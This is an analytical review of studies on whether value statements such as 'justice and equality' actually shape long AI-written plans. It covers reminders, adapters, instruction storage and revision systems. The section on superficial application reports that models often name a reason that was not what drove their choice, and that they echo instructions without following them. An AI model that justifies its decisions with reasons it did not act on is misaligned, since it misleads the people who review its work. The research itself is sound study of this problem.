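People often test a model with a quick question before they trust it with a long task. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2026) examined whether the values in models' short answers match those in their long ones. The study tested five families of small models (fewer than ten billion parameters each) before and after instruction tuning.

For the short answers, each model chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. Each action had a set of values attached, and the researchers estimated how strongly the model favoured each of 301 values from its choices. For the long answers, the model had to give 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those that reflected the values it preferred most. GPT-4o then labelled the values in each argument. The strength of a value v was

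w(v) = −average of (position of the first argument with v / number of arguments).

A value that first appears in the second of ten arguments scores −0.2 for that answer, and one that first appears in the ninth scores −0.9, so higher scores mean the value tends to come earlier.

The strengths measured from short and long answers correlated weakly, and instruction tuning improved the match only modestly. One measure uses decisions and the other uses the order of arguments, so they might disagree even if the model's preferences were stable.

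Comparing long answers of different lengths avoids that problem, and consistency was limited there too. Answers with 10 and 20 arguments were more similar to each other than either was to answers with 5. Agreement was generally lower on 63 questions about public matters such as crime, health and automation than on the everyday dilemmas. This matters here because a town plan raises many such questions.

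Some of the inconsistency was probably due to chance. When Nair and Wang had models answer the same prompt ten times, the order of values varied between runs, especially for OLMo. Larger and newer models may be more consistent, but until someone tests them, users can't assume that a model's short answer to "Would you put the clinic in the south?" reliably predicts what its forty-page plan will say.

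### Values in everyday use

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, studied how Claude responds when real users express values. They selected 308,210 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025 that called for judgement rather than mainly facts, and used Claude to label them. Users expressed values in 64.3% of these conversations. The table shows how Claude responded.

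| Response to the user's values | Share of all the conversations | Share of those where the user expressed values |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | 43.9% |
| Mild support | 14.5% | 22.6% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% | 14.9% |
| Reframing toward another perspective | 6.6% | 10.3% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 4.7% |

Claude strongly resisted mainly values like rule-breaking and gave its strongest support to prosocial values such as community building. It would presumably support "justice and equality" too, so if a plan neglects them, open resistance is probably not the reason.

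The researchers also measured *mirroring*, where the same value appears on both sides of the conversation. It occurred in 20.1% of supportive conversations, 15.3% of those with reframing and 1.2% of those with strong resistance. So Claude usually supported users without repeating their values. When users valued competence, for instance, Claude often expressed accountability. Claude also tended to leave its values implicit in routine supportive exchanges and to state them more openly when it resisted or reframed. A plan could similarly serve equality without mentioning it much, so a low count of value words doesn't prove that the plan neglects the value.

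These figures are correlations, so they don't show that the user's value caused anything. The study had no control in which the same user made the same request without expressing a value, and it did not record whether the user or Claude expressed a value first. Claude also labelled its own conversations. Human reviewers accepted 98.8% of the extracted values, but they checked only whether a label fitted the conversation, not whether the value shaped the reply.

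Anthropic's July 2026 follow-up, *Claude's values across models and languages*, covered 309,815 conversations with three newer models in 20 languages. It reduced 339 values to four scales, such as warmth versus rigour, which together captured 15% of the variation. The three models' averages differed little compared with the variation between conversations.

The researchers statistically removed the effect of users' expressed values to isolate the model's own tendencies. That is sensible for their purpose, but it removes the effect that a value statement is supposed to have. Anthropic lists whether a system prompt can reliably steer the expressed values as future work.

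### Forms of superficial application

A town plan can apply "justice and equality" superficially in at least five ways. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others, and none of the studies has measured them by comparing long plans written with and without a value statement.

In the simplest form of superficial application, a model uses the vocabulary of a value without changing its decisions. Richter and colleagues documented something close to this when an agent told to be fair added a step that had nothing to do with skin tone. Rakshit and colleagues clearly expected it too, since they instructed the revision system they built to change the advice itself and "not just add vague value words".

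A subtler version attaches the value to a decision that the model made on other grounds. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, documented this in short choices. In one set of questions, models chose between two policies that each had a low, medium or high rating for effectiveness, compliance, safety and ease of implementation. They also named the rating that mattered most. From thousands of earlier choices by each model, the researchers estimated how much weight each rating really had:

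log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ β_f d_f.

Here p is the probability of choosing policy A, d_f is A's lead over B on rating f, and β_f is the weight of that rating. The rating whose product β_f d_f most favours the predicted choice is probably the main reason for the decision.

The models named this driver as their reason in 70% of the policy choices, and in 61% of choices when questions about drugs and software were included. GPT-5 mini did best, naming the driver in 85% of policy choices when it reasoned first. The driver is estimated with a formula that predicted 83% of the policy choices correctly, so some mismatches may be the formula's errors. Even so, when a model writes in a chapter that a clinic's site was chosen for equality, that may not be why the model chose it. Both versions of this form could occur in a long plan, but this is an inference.

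A plan could also confine its values to the opening and closing chapters, because plans usually discuss principles there, while a drainage chapter mostly follows technical conventions. No study here has tested this possibility. The pattern would differ from ordinary fading. If equality disappears after the housing chapter and returns in the conclusion, the statement was still available to the model, which didn't apply it in between. Counting mentions would not be enough to establish this, because the middle chapters might promote equality without naming it.

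In short experiments, models have settled on one meaning of equality without being told which to use. When Hosseini and Khanna asked for a "fair" allocation, models mostly moved toward envy-free ones, and the models that Zhao and colleagues tested mostly chose equal distribution over need. It is plausible, but not documented, that a model would do this in a long plan without saying so. It might give every district the same clinic hours and never mention that poorer districts could have had longer hours instead. The reader would then see a consistent plan and not realise there had been a choice.

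Conflicts between values can disappear in the same way. Suppose the plan promises lower bus fares for poorer households and a flood wall for the whole town, but the budget can't cover both. A plan that praises both measures doesn't settle which matters more. VALDI partly documents how this might happen. Achievement was missing from 62% of the answers whose reasoning had included it, and power from 83%, so readers often wouldn't learn that these values had appeared in the reasoning. Rakshit and colleagues did not check whether the missing values conflicted with those that remained, so the link between suppressed values and hidden conflicts is an inference.

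Finally, a plan may include equality measures that have no budget or responsible body, such as an "equity office" without staff. People write such plans. According to the Tyndall Centre's *New framework reveals patterns in urban climate adaptation planning*, around 85% of the city climate plans in one analysis named the bodies that would carry them out, but only 32% allocated a specific budget. Models may do the same. This is an inference, but the omissions that dominated the failures in MA-Bench make it more likely.

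Readers can check whether a model treats equality superficially by comparing the equality measures with the rest of its plan. If 80% of the road projects have a budget and only 20% of the equality measures do, the model has treated equality more superficially than roads. Missing budgets alone wouldn't show this, because the other measures might be unfunded as well.

### Two drafts with the same budget

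In an invented example, a model writes two 15,000-word drafts of the town plan. Draft A mentions equity twice and draft B 40 times. Half of the town's 40,000 residents live in the richer north and half in the poorer south. Both drafts spend $70 million on the north and $30 million on the south, with the same projects, dates and funding sources.

| Method | Draft A | Draft B | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
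| Word count | 0.13 mentions per 1,000 words | 2.67 mentions per 1,000 words | B is 20 times as committed to equity |
| LLM judge, asked whether the plan encourages universalism | probably yes | probably yes | both plans support equality |
| LLM judge, asked to rate commitment to equity | probably lower | probably higher | B is better |
| Budget comparison | $3,500 per northern resident, $1,500 per southern resident | the same | the drafts do not differ |

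The word count accurately measures the drafts' language but gives the wrong result for their decisions. It would rank both above a third draft that never used the word "equity" but divided the money evenly.

The judge's verdict depends on what it is asked. A judge using VALDI's three labels might give both drafts a +1 because both describe equity favorably, and the labels would then reflect neither the difference in wording nor the unequal budget. A judge that rates commitment on a scale would probably rate draft B higher for its 38 extra mentions. A simple check is to replace "equity" and similar words with neutral ones and have the judge rate the drafts again. If B loses its lead, the judge was scoring vocabulary. It would be better to have the judge list what each side of town receives before it gives a rating.

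A model may also apply different standards when it judges than when it plans. *GYROval* (2026) tested 20 models, and their answers favoured personal freedom over obedience 80% of the time when they judged someone else's behaviour, but 57% of the time when they acted for a user. If something similar is true of equality, a model could criticise a budget as unequal even though it would have written the same budget for a user.

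The budget comparison comes closest to what the residents would experience. If draft A came from the prompt without the value statement and draft B from the prompt with it, and repeated runs gave the same result, the statement would have changed the plan's wording but not its spending, a clear case of superficial application.

But a budget comparison needs context too. If 28,000 people lived in the north and 12,000 in the south, the same 70 to 30 split would come to $2,500 per person in both areas. Whether that is fair depends on whether equality means equal spending or more for those who need it, which can't be settled from the budget alone. The comparison also wouldn't show whether a draft paid for the same split with a property tax instead of higher bus fares, which could matter more to a poor household in the south than the location of the next clinic.

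## Intervention studies: definitions, reminders and revision

A value statement can fail in a long plan because it loses influence as the text grows, because the model doesn't work out what the value requires, or because the model considers the value in its reasoning and then leaves it out of the text. Reminders, separate storage and extra attention can keep an instruction influential for longer, but they don't explain what it means, as definitions can. Revision can repair a draft whatever caused the fault, if the reviewer recognises it.

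Researchers have tested several of these remedies only on things other than values, and none of the tests below involved a long plan.

| Remedy | Tested on | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders | a persona, and topics such as superhero stories | more text in the prompt |
| Separate storage | format rules | software that assembles the context |
| Extra attention | answering in French | access to the model's internal computations |
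| Revision | values that the model itself professes | several more model calls per answer |
| Definitions and rules | fairness in allocations and code | someone who decides what the value means |

### Reminders

Liang and colleagues restored their coding agents' values before every session but didn't test the agents without this reminder. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) included such a control in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*. In 1,200 conversations, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 or one of two smaller models played a student with ADHD who told a friend about the school day over 28 turns. After every four turns, the same four models rated the latest messages for 18 symptoms, each from 0 to 3, for a total score between 0 and 54.

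The reminders had three kinds of content:

- a generic reminder, two fixed sentences that told the model to remember its persona
- the complete persona text
- a specific instruction, in which another model described the symptoms that the student was now showing too little or too much

The software sent reminders either after turns 8, 16 and 24 or when the score had moved about 4.3 points from its level after turn 4. Each reminder stayed in the model's context only for the next reply.

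| Reminder | Timing | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| generic | fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| generic | triggered | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| complete text | fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| complete text | triggered | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| specific | triggered | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Every kind of reminder slowed the decline, but none stopped it. The percentages cover only the period after turn 8, when reminders could first have an effect. With specific instructions, the score fell by about 1.6 points in that period, out of a total loss of 7.7, so most of the loss came before the first reminder. If value statements lose influence in the same way, a reminder halfway through a plan may come too late to prevent much of the loss.

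Triggered reminders had no consistent advantage over fixed ones, and they didn't save effort. The software sent a median of four or five generic or complete reminders when it waited for drift, compared with three on the fixed schedule. A user who requests a plan chapter by chapter can therefore repeat the value statement each time. Repeating the whole text worked somewhat better than the generic reminder, although the difference was not significant when Leins and colleagues analysed strong and moderate symptoms separately.

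The effect of a reminder also wore off quickly. When reminders contained the complete text and came at fixed times, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points over four-turn stretches that began with a reminder and fell by an average of 5.2 points over the others. The 5.2-point fall includes the steep early decline. The software also deleted each reminder after one reply, whereas a user's reminder would stay in the conversation.

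The result for specific instructions is promising but hard to interpret, because the same 18 symptoms guided the corrections and determined the score. The instructions may have led the model to display those symptoms without making it a more convincing student. The method also needs ratings throughout the conversation and another model to write the corrections, and Leins and colleagues did not measure how much computing it takes in total.

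A similar reminder for the town plan might say, "The transport chapter cut the southern bus route, so consider this when you place the clinic." That gives the model more information than "Remember equality", but nobody has tested it here. There may also be less drift for reminders to correct, because equality is close to many models' defaults. Leins and colleagues left out students with mild symptoms because earlier work had found little drift in them.

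*DIAL* (2026) compares an instruction given once with the same instruction given every turn. Gemma-2-9B had to answer ten requests in a row while bringing in a topic, such as characters in superhero stories. Two LLM judges scored the topic's presence from 0 to 2. When the instruction came only in the first message, the score fell from 1.44 in the first reply to 0.64 in the second and 0.20 in the tenth, close to the 0.16 of a model with no instruction. When every message repeated the instruction, the tenth reply still scored 1.27.

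The sudden drop after the first reply may have happened because the model treated the instruction as applying only to the request it came with, rather than because the instruction's effect gradually faded. If so, adding "in every chapter" to a value statement could help, and it would lengthen the prompt by only three words.

A response can still score high for a topic without the topic changing its advice. In one example, a model explaining how to become an author compared a writer's story with Superman's drive to protect the innocent. The topic shaped the comparison, but the advice could have been the same without it.

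### Strengthening an instruction at every token

The main proposal in *DIAL* is an adapter, a small trained addition to the model, that strengthens an instruction while the model writes. Let p₀(y) be the probability of the next token y without the instruction and p₁(y) its probability with the instruction. The adapter learns to approximate

p_α(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1−α) p₁(y)^α,

where α sets the strength. At α = 1, the formula gives the same probabilities as an ordinary prompt, and at α = 2 it doubles the instruction's effect on a logarithmic scale.

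Suppose a value statement raises the probability of "equitable" from 1% to 3%. At α = 2, the formula gives 0.03²/0.01, or 9%, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. But if the statement doesn't change any of the probabilities at the word that gives the clinic's location, no setting of α will change them either. The method can therefore strengthen a superficial effect as easily as an effect on decisions.

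When the topic was given only once, the adapter kept the score at 0.69 in the tenth reply. Combining the adapter with a repeated instruction gave a score of 1.62. Training took about four hours on one high-end graphics processor. Strong settings can make the text less coherent, and the method needs access to the model's weights, which users of most commercial models don't have.

### Storing instructions separately

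Software can also keep standing instructions apart from the rest of a conversation. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs*, built a system that assembles a new context for every reply:

1. A small classifier decides whether the user's message is a standing instruction. If it is, the software stores the text.
2. The software compares the current request with every earlier exchange.
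3. It includes closely related exchanges in full. For moderately related ones, it keeps the user's words and compresses the model's reply. It leaves out the rest.
4. The model receives the stored instructions, the selected exchanges and the new request.

A program scored how well replies followed a standing rule, such as a required first word or a length limit. Higher scores are better, but Hong and colleagues don't state the maximum, and the score is separate from the 0-to-10 scale on which GPT-4 judged reply quality. It is therefore mainly useful for comparing versions of the system with each other.

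| Version | Adherence score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model with the full conversation | 5.76 |
| Compressed replies only | 7.37 |
| Compression and selection, no instruction store | 1.95 |
| Complete system | 8.18 |

Removing the instruction store cut the score from 8.18 to 1.95. Without the store, the software treated a standing rule like any other old message and included it only if it resembled the current request. "Begin all your responses with the letter R" has little in common with a request to describe a pottery kit, so the rule may often not have reached the model. The drop therefore doesn't measure how fast an instruction fades. The fairer comparison for a user is between the ordinary model's 5.76 and the complete system's 8.18.

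Part of that gain probably came from removing the model's own text. A version that kept all of the model's earlier replies scored 6.63, and one that discarded them all scored 7.89. This fits the evidence that models continue the pattern of their past output. Storing a rule also doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. In one example, the complete system still began an e-mail with "Subject" when the stored rule required it to begin with R.

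The system was trained and tested mainly on a model with seven billion parameters. In conversations averaging more than 60 turns, the system shortened the average response time from 27.3 to 9.4 seconds, because the model had less text to process. In two-turn conversations, it made replies about 12% slower.

Someone could write a town plan in the same way, putting the value statement at the top of every chapter's prompt and leaving out most of the earlier chapters. But equality depends on what each side of town has received overall, so the software would also have to store the earlier decisions. The classifier might also miss the value statement, because its prompt describes standing instructions as those that affect things such as style, format, length or language, and "Treat justice and equality as axioms" is none of these. Even on 418 ordinary test messages, it missed 4 of the 38 standing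 instructions and wrongly flagged 21 other messages.

### Extra attention and echoing

Xiang also tested whether the attention boost described earlier makes models follow a prompt for longer. This time, the boost multiplied the prompt's weights by (n/P)^s instead of n/P, where P is the number of tokens in the prompt, n is the number in the context, and s sets the strength. At s = 0.5, the ten-token statement about equality would get about 50 times its usual weight before rescaling at the end of a 25,000-token plan.

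In the test, two Qwen models each had to write 2,048 tokens under a system prompt that told them to answer only in French. A boost of s = 0.5 raised the share of outputs entirely in French from 31% to 94% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%, depending on the boost. A constant boost of the same average strength worked as well in the larger model, so the benefit came from the extra attention rather than from increasing it as the text grew.

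The boost also raised the share of the larger model's outputs that discussed the instruction in their second half, from 19% to between 56% and 69%. This *echoing* resembles superficial application, because the text discusses the instruction more without necessarily following it any better. A plan written with a similar boost might mention justice and equality in every chapter and still put the clinic in the north, and a judge that rewarded such mentions would record an improvement.

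Some of the echoing occurred because the test made the model keep writing to a fixed length, often after its story had ended. In eight-turn conversations where replies could end naturally, weaker boosts did not increase echoing in the later replies. The share of conversations that stayed in French throughout rose from 78% to 84% and 91%, but with only 32 conversations per condition, these gains may be due to chance.

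The boost also makes predictions worse. In a different small model, s = 0.5 raised perplexity by 2.6% on text unrelated to the prompt. In an earlier run on three scenes, the increase was 2.7% on human-written text and 1.3% on text the model had generated from the prompt. The increase might therefore be small for a plan that is about its prompt, but the test did not measure whether a value would influence the plan's decisions.

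### Revising the draft

Rakshit and colleagues took a different approach with VIVALDI, a system that checks a draft for values and rewrites it. Rakshit and colleagues used it to bring GPT-4o's advice closer to the values that the model had professed for each request. The version that revises answers works as follows:

1. The LLM judge from VALDI gives each of the ten values in the draft a label of +1, 0 or −1.
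2. The system compares these labels with the target. A value can be missing, overexpressed or the opposite of what the target requires.
3. A planning model writes instructions for repairing each mismatch.
4. Another model rewrites the answer.
5. The judge labels the new answer, and the system keeps it only if at least as many values match the target as before.

A second version repairs the reasoning and then generates an answer from it. A third also rewrites the answer if too few values match. Each can make one or two attempts. The table shows results for 500 requests, measured by the alignment score and steps of distance described earlier.

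| Method | Alignment score | Steps from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no revision | 0.451 | 3.4 |
| Answer after reasoning, no revision | 0.432 | 3.5 |
| Revise the answer, one attempt | 0.539 | 2.5 |
| Revise the answer, two attempts | 0.577 | 2.2 |
| Revise the reasoning, two attempts | 0.444 | 3.3 |
| Revise both, two attempts | 0.521 | 2.9 |

Revising the answer closed about a third of the gap, while revising only the reasoning hardly changed it. This is probably because values in the reasoning are often missing from the answer, so corrections to the reasoning can easily be lost too.

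The comparison also favours revising the answer, because the revision method rejects any rewrite that lowers the number of matching values, and the judge that identifies those matches also provides the labels for the final score. Some improvement was therefore almost guaranteed. Rakshit and colleagues acknowledge that the gains may partly reflect the judge's particular criteria.

This raises the objection that VIVALDI might reward wording. Rakshit and colleagues told the rewriting model to change the recommendation itself and not to name the values. They also had people compare revised and unrevised answers to 60 requests without knowing which was which. Excluding ties, people preferred the revised answer in 68% of comparisons after one attempt and 65% after two. Revising the reasoning instead gave 57% and 60%, and revising both gave 72% and 71%.

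These preferences support the claim that revising the answer helps, but each figure is based on at most 60 comparisons, so the margin of error is at least 12 percentage points. They provide no evidence that the second attempt helped, although it raised the judge's score. They also don't fully resolve the objection about wording. The raters saw the target values and chose the answer that better demonstrated those values, so eloquent language could have influenced the raters too.

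*VIAS* (2026), which concerns steering models toward an organisation's values, gives raters stricter rules. They must use the supplied definition of each value, judge only what the reply proposes to do, and give no credit for naming the value or promising to uphold it. Two people following these rules agreed on 76.6% of 248 labels, but kappa was only 0.25. These figures imply chance agreement of about 69%, presumably because one label was much more common than the others. Raters can therefore find it hard to agree on what serves a value even when clear rules tell them to ignore wording.

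VIVALDI would need some changes before it could check a plan against a user's values. A user who states only justice and equality has specified one of the ten Schwartz values, universalism. If the system set the other nine to 0, it would treat the flood wall's contribution to security as overexpressed and try to weaken it. The number of model calls would also grow with the number of chapters. After the draft is written, one round takes up to six calls: two to label the draft, one to plan, one to rewrite and two to label the result. A system that revises each chapter separately could also miss an inequality that appears only in the combined budgets.

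### Turning values into rules and checks

Reviewers can judge decisions more easily if they know which decisions a value requires. Huang, Qin and colleagues gave models the value's name, a definition and examples of behaviour before asking them to choose a matching action. The high accuracy they report may therefore overstate how well models apply a value when given only its name.

The allocation and code experiments described earlier tested more exact wording about fairness. This wording often changed what a model attempted, but the model still needed the ability and information to succeed. More forceful wording does not replace a definition, and it did not make openness work better for the coding agents that Liang and colleagues tested.

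Definitions can themselves be vague. *C-VARC* (2025), a collection of Chinese value rules, defines justice as "Fairness in procedures, institutions, and resource allocation". This definition indicates where to look for injustice but doesn't settle who should get the clinic. Its guidelines call for concise rules about an action. According to them, a rule that is too specific only repeats the situation and adds a verdict, while one that is too vague loses its connection to the situation.

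For the town plan, a user could write rules between these extremes and add a check for each chapter:

| Concern | Decision rule | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Need | If the town can afford only one facility at first, build it where residents have the longest journeys. | Compare the chosen site with the journey times. |
| Cost | No new charge may take a larger share of income from poorer households than from richer ones. | Calculate the charge for a poor and a rich household. |
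| Delivery | Every measure for the poorer side needs a date, a budget and a responsible body. | List the measures that lack any of these. |

These rules are plausible but untested. They also reflect choices that the word "equality" leaves open. For example, the first rule puts need above equal spending, so a user who wants the same budget for both sides would need a different rule. A running list of what each side has received and paid would make it possible to check the whole plan.

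An experiment could compare plans written with only the value statement, with a definition, with the rules, and with the rules plus a revision after each chapter. It should score both decisions that the rules cover and some that they don't mention, such as protection for tenants. If only the covered decisions improved, the model would have followed the rules without applying the value more widely.
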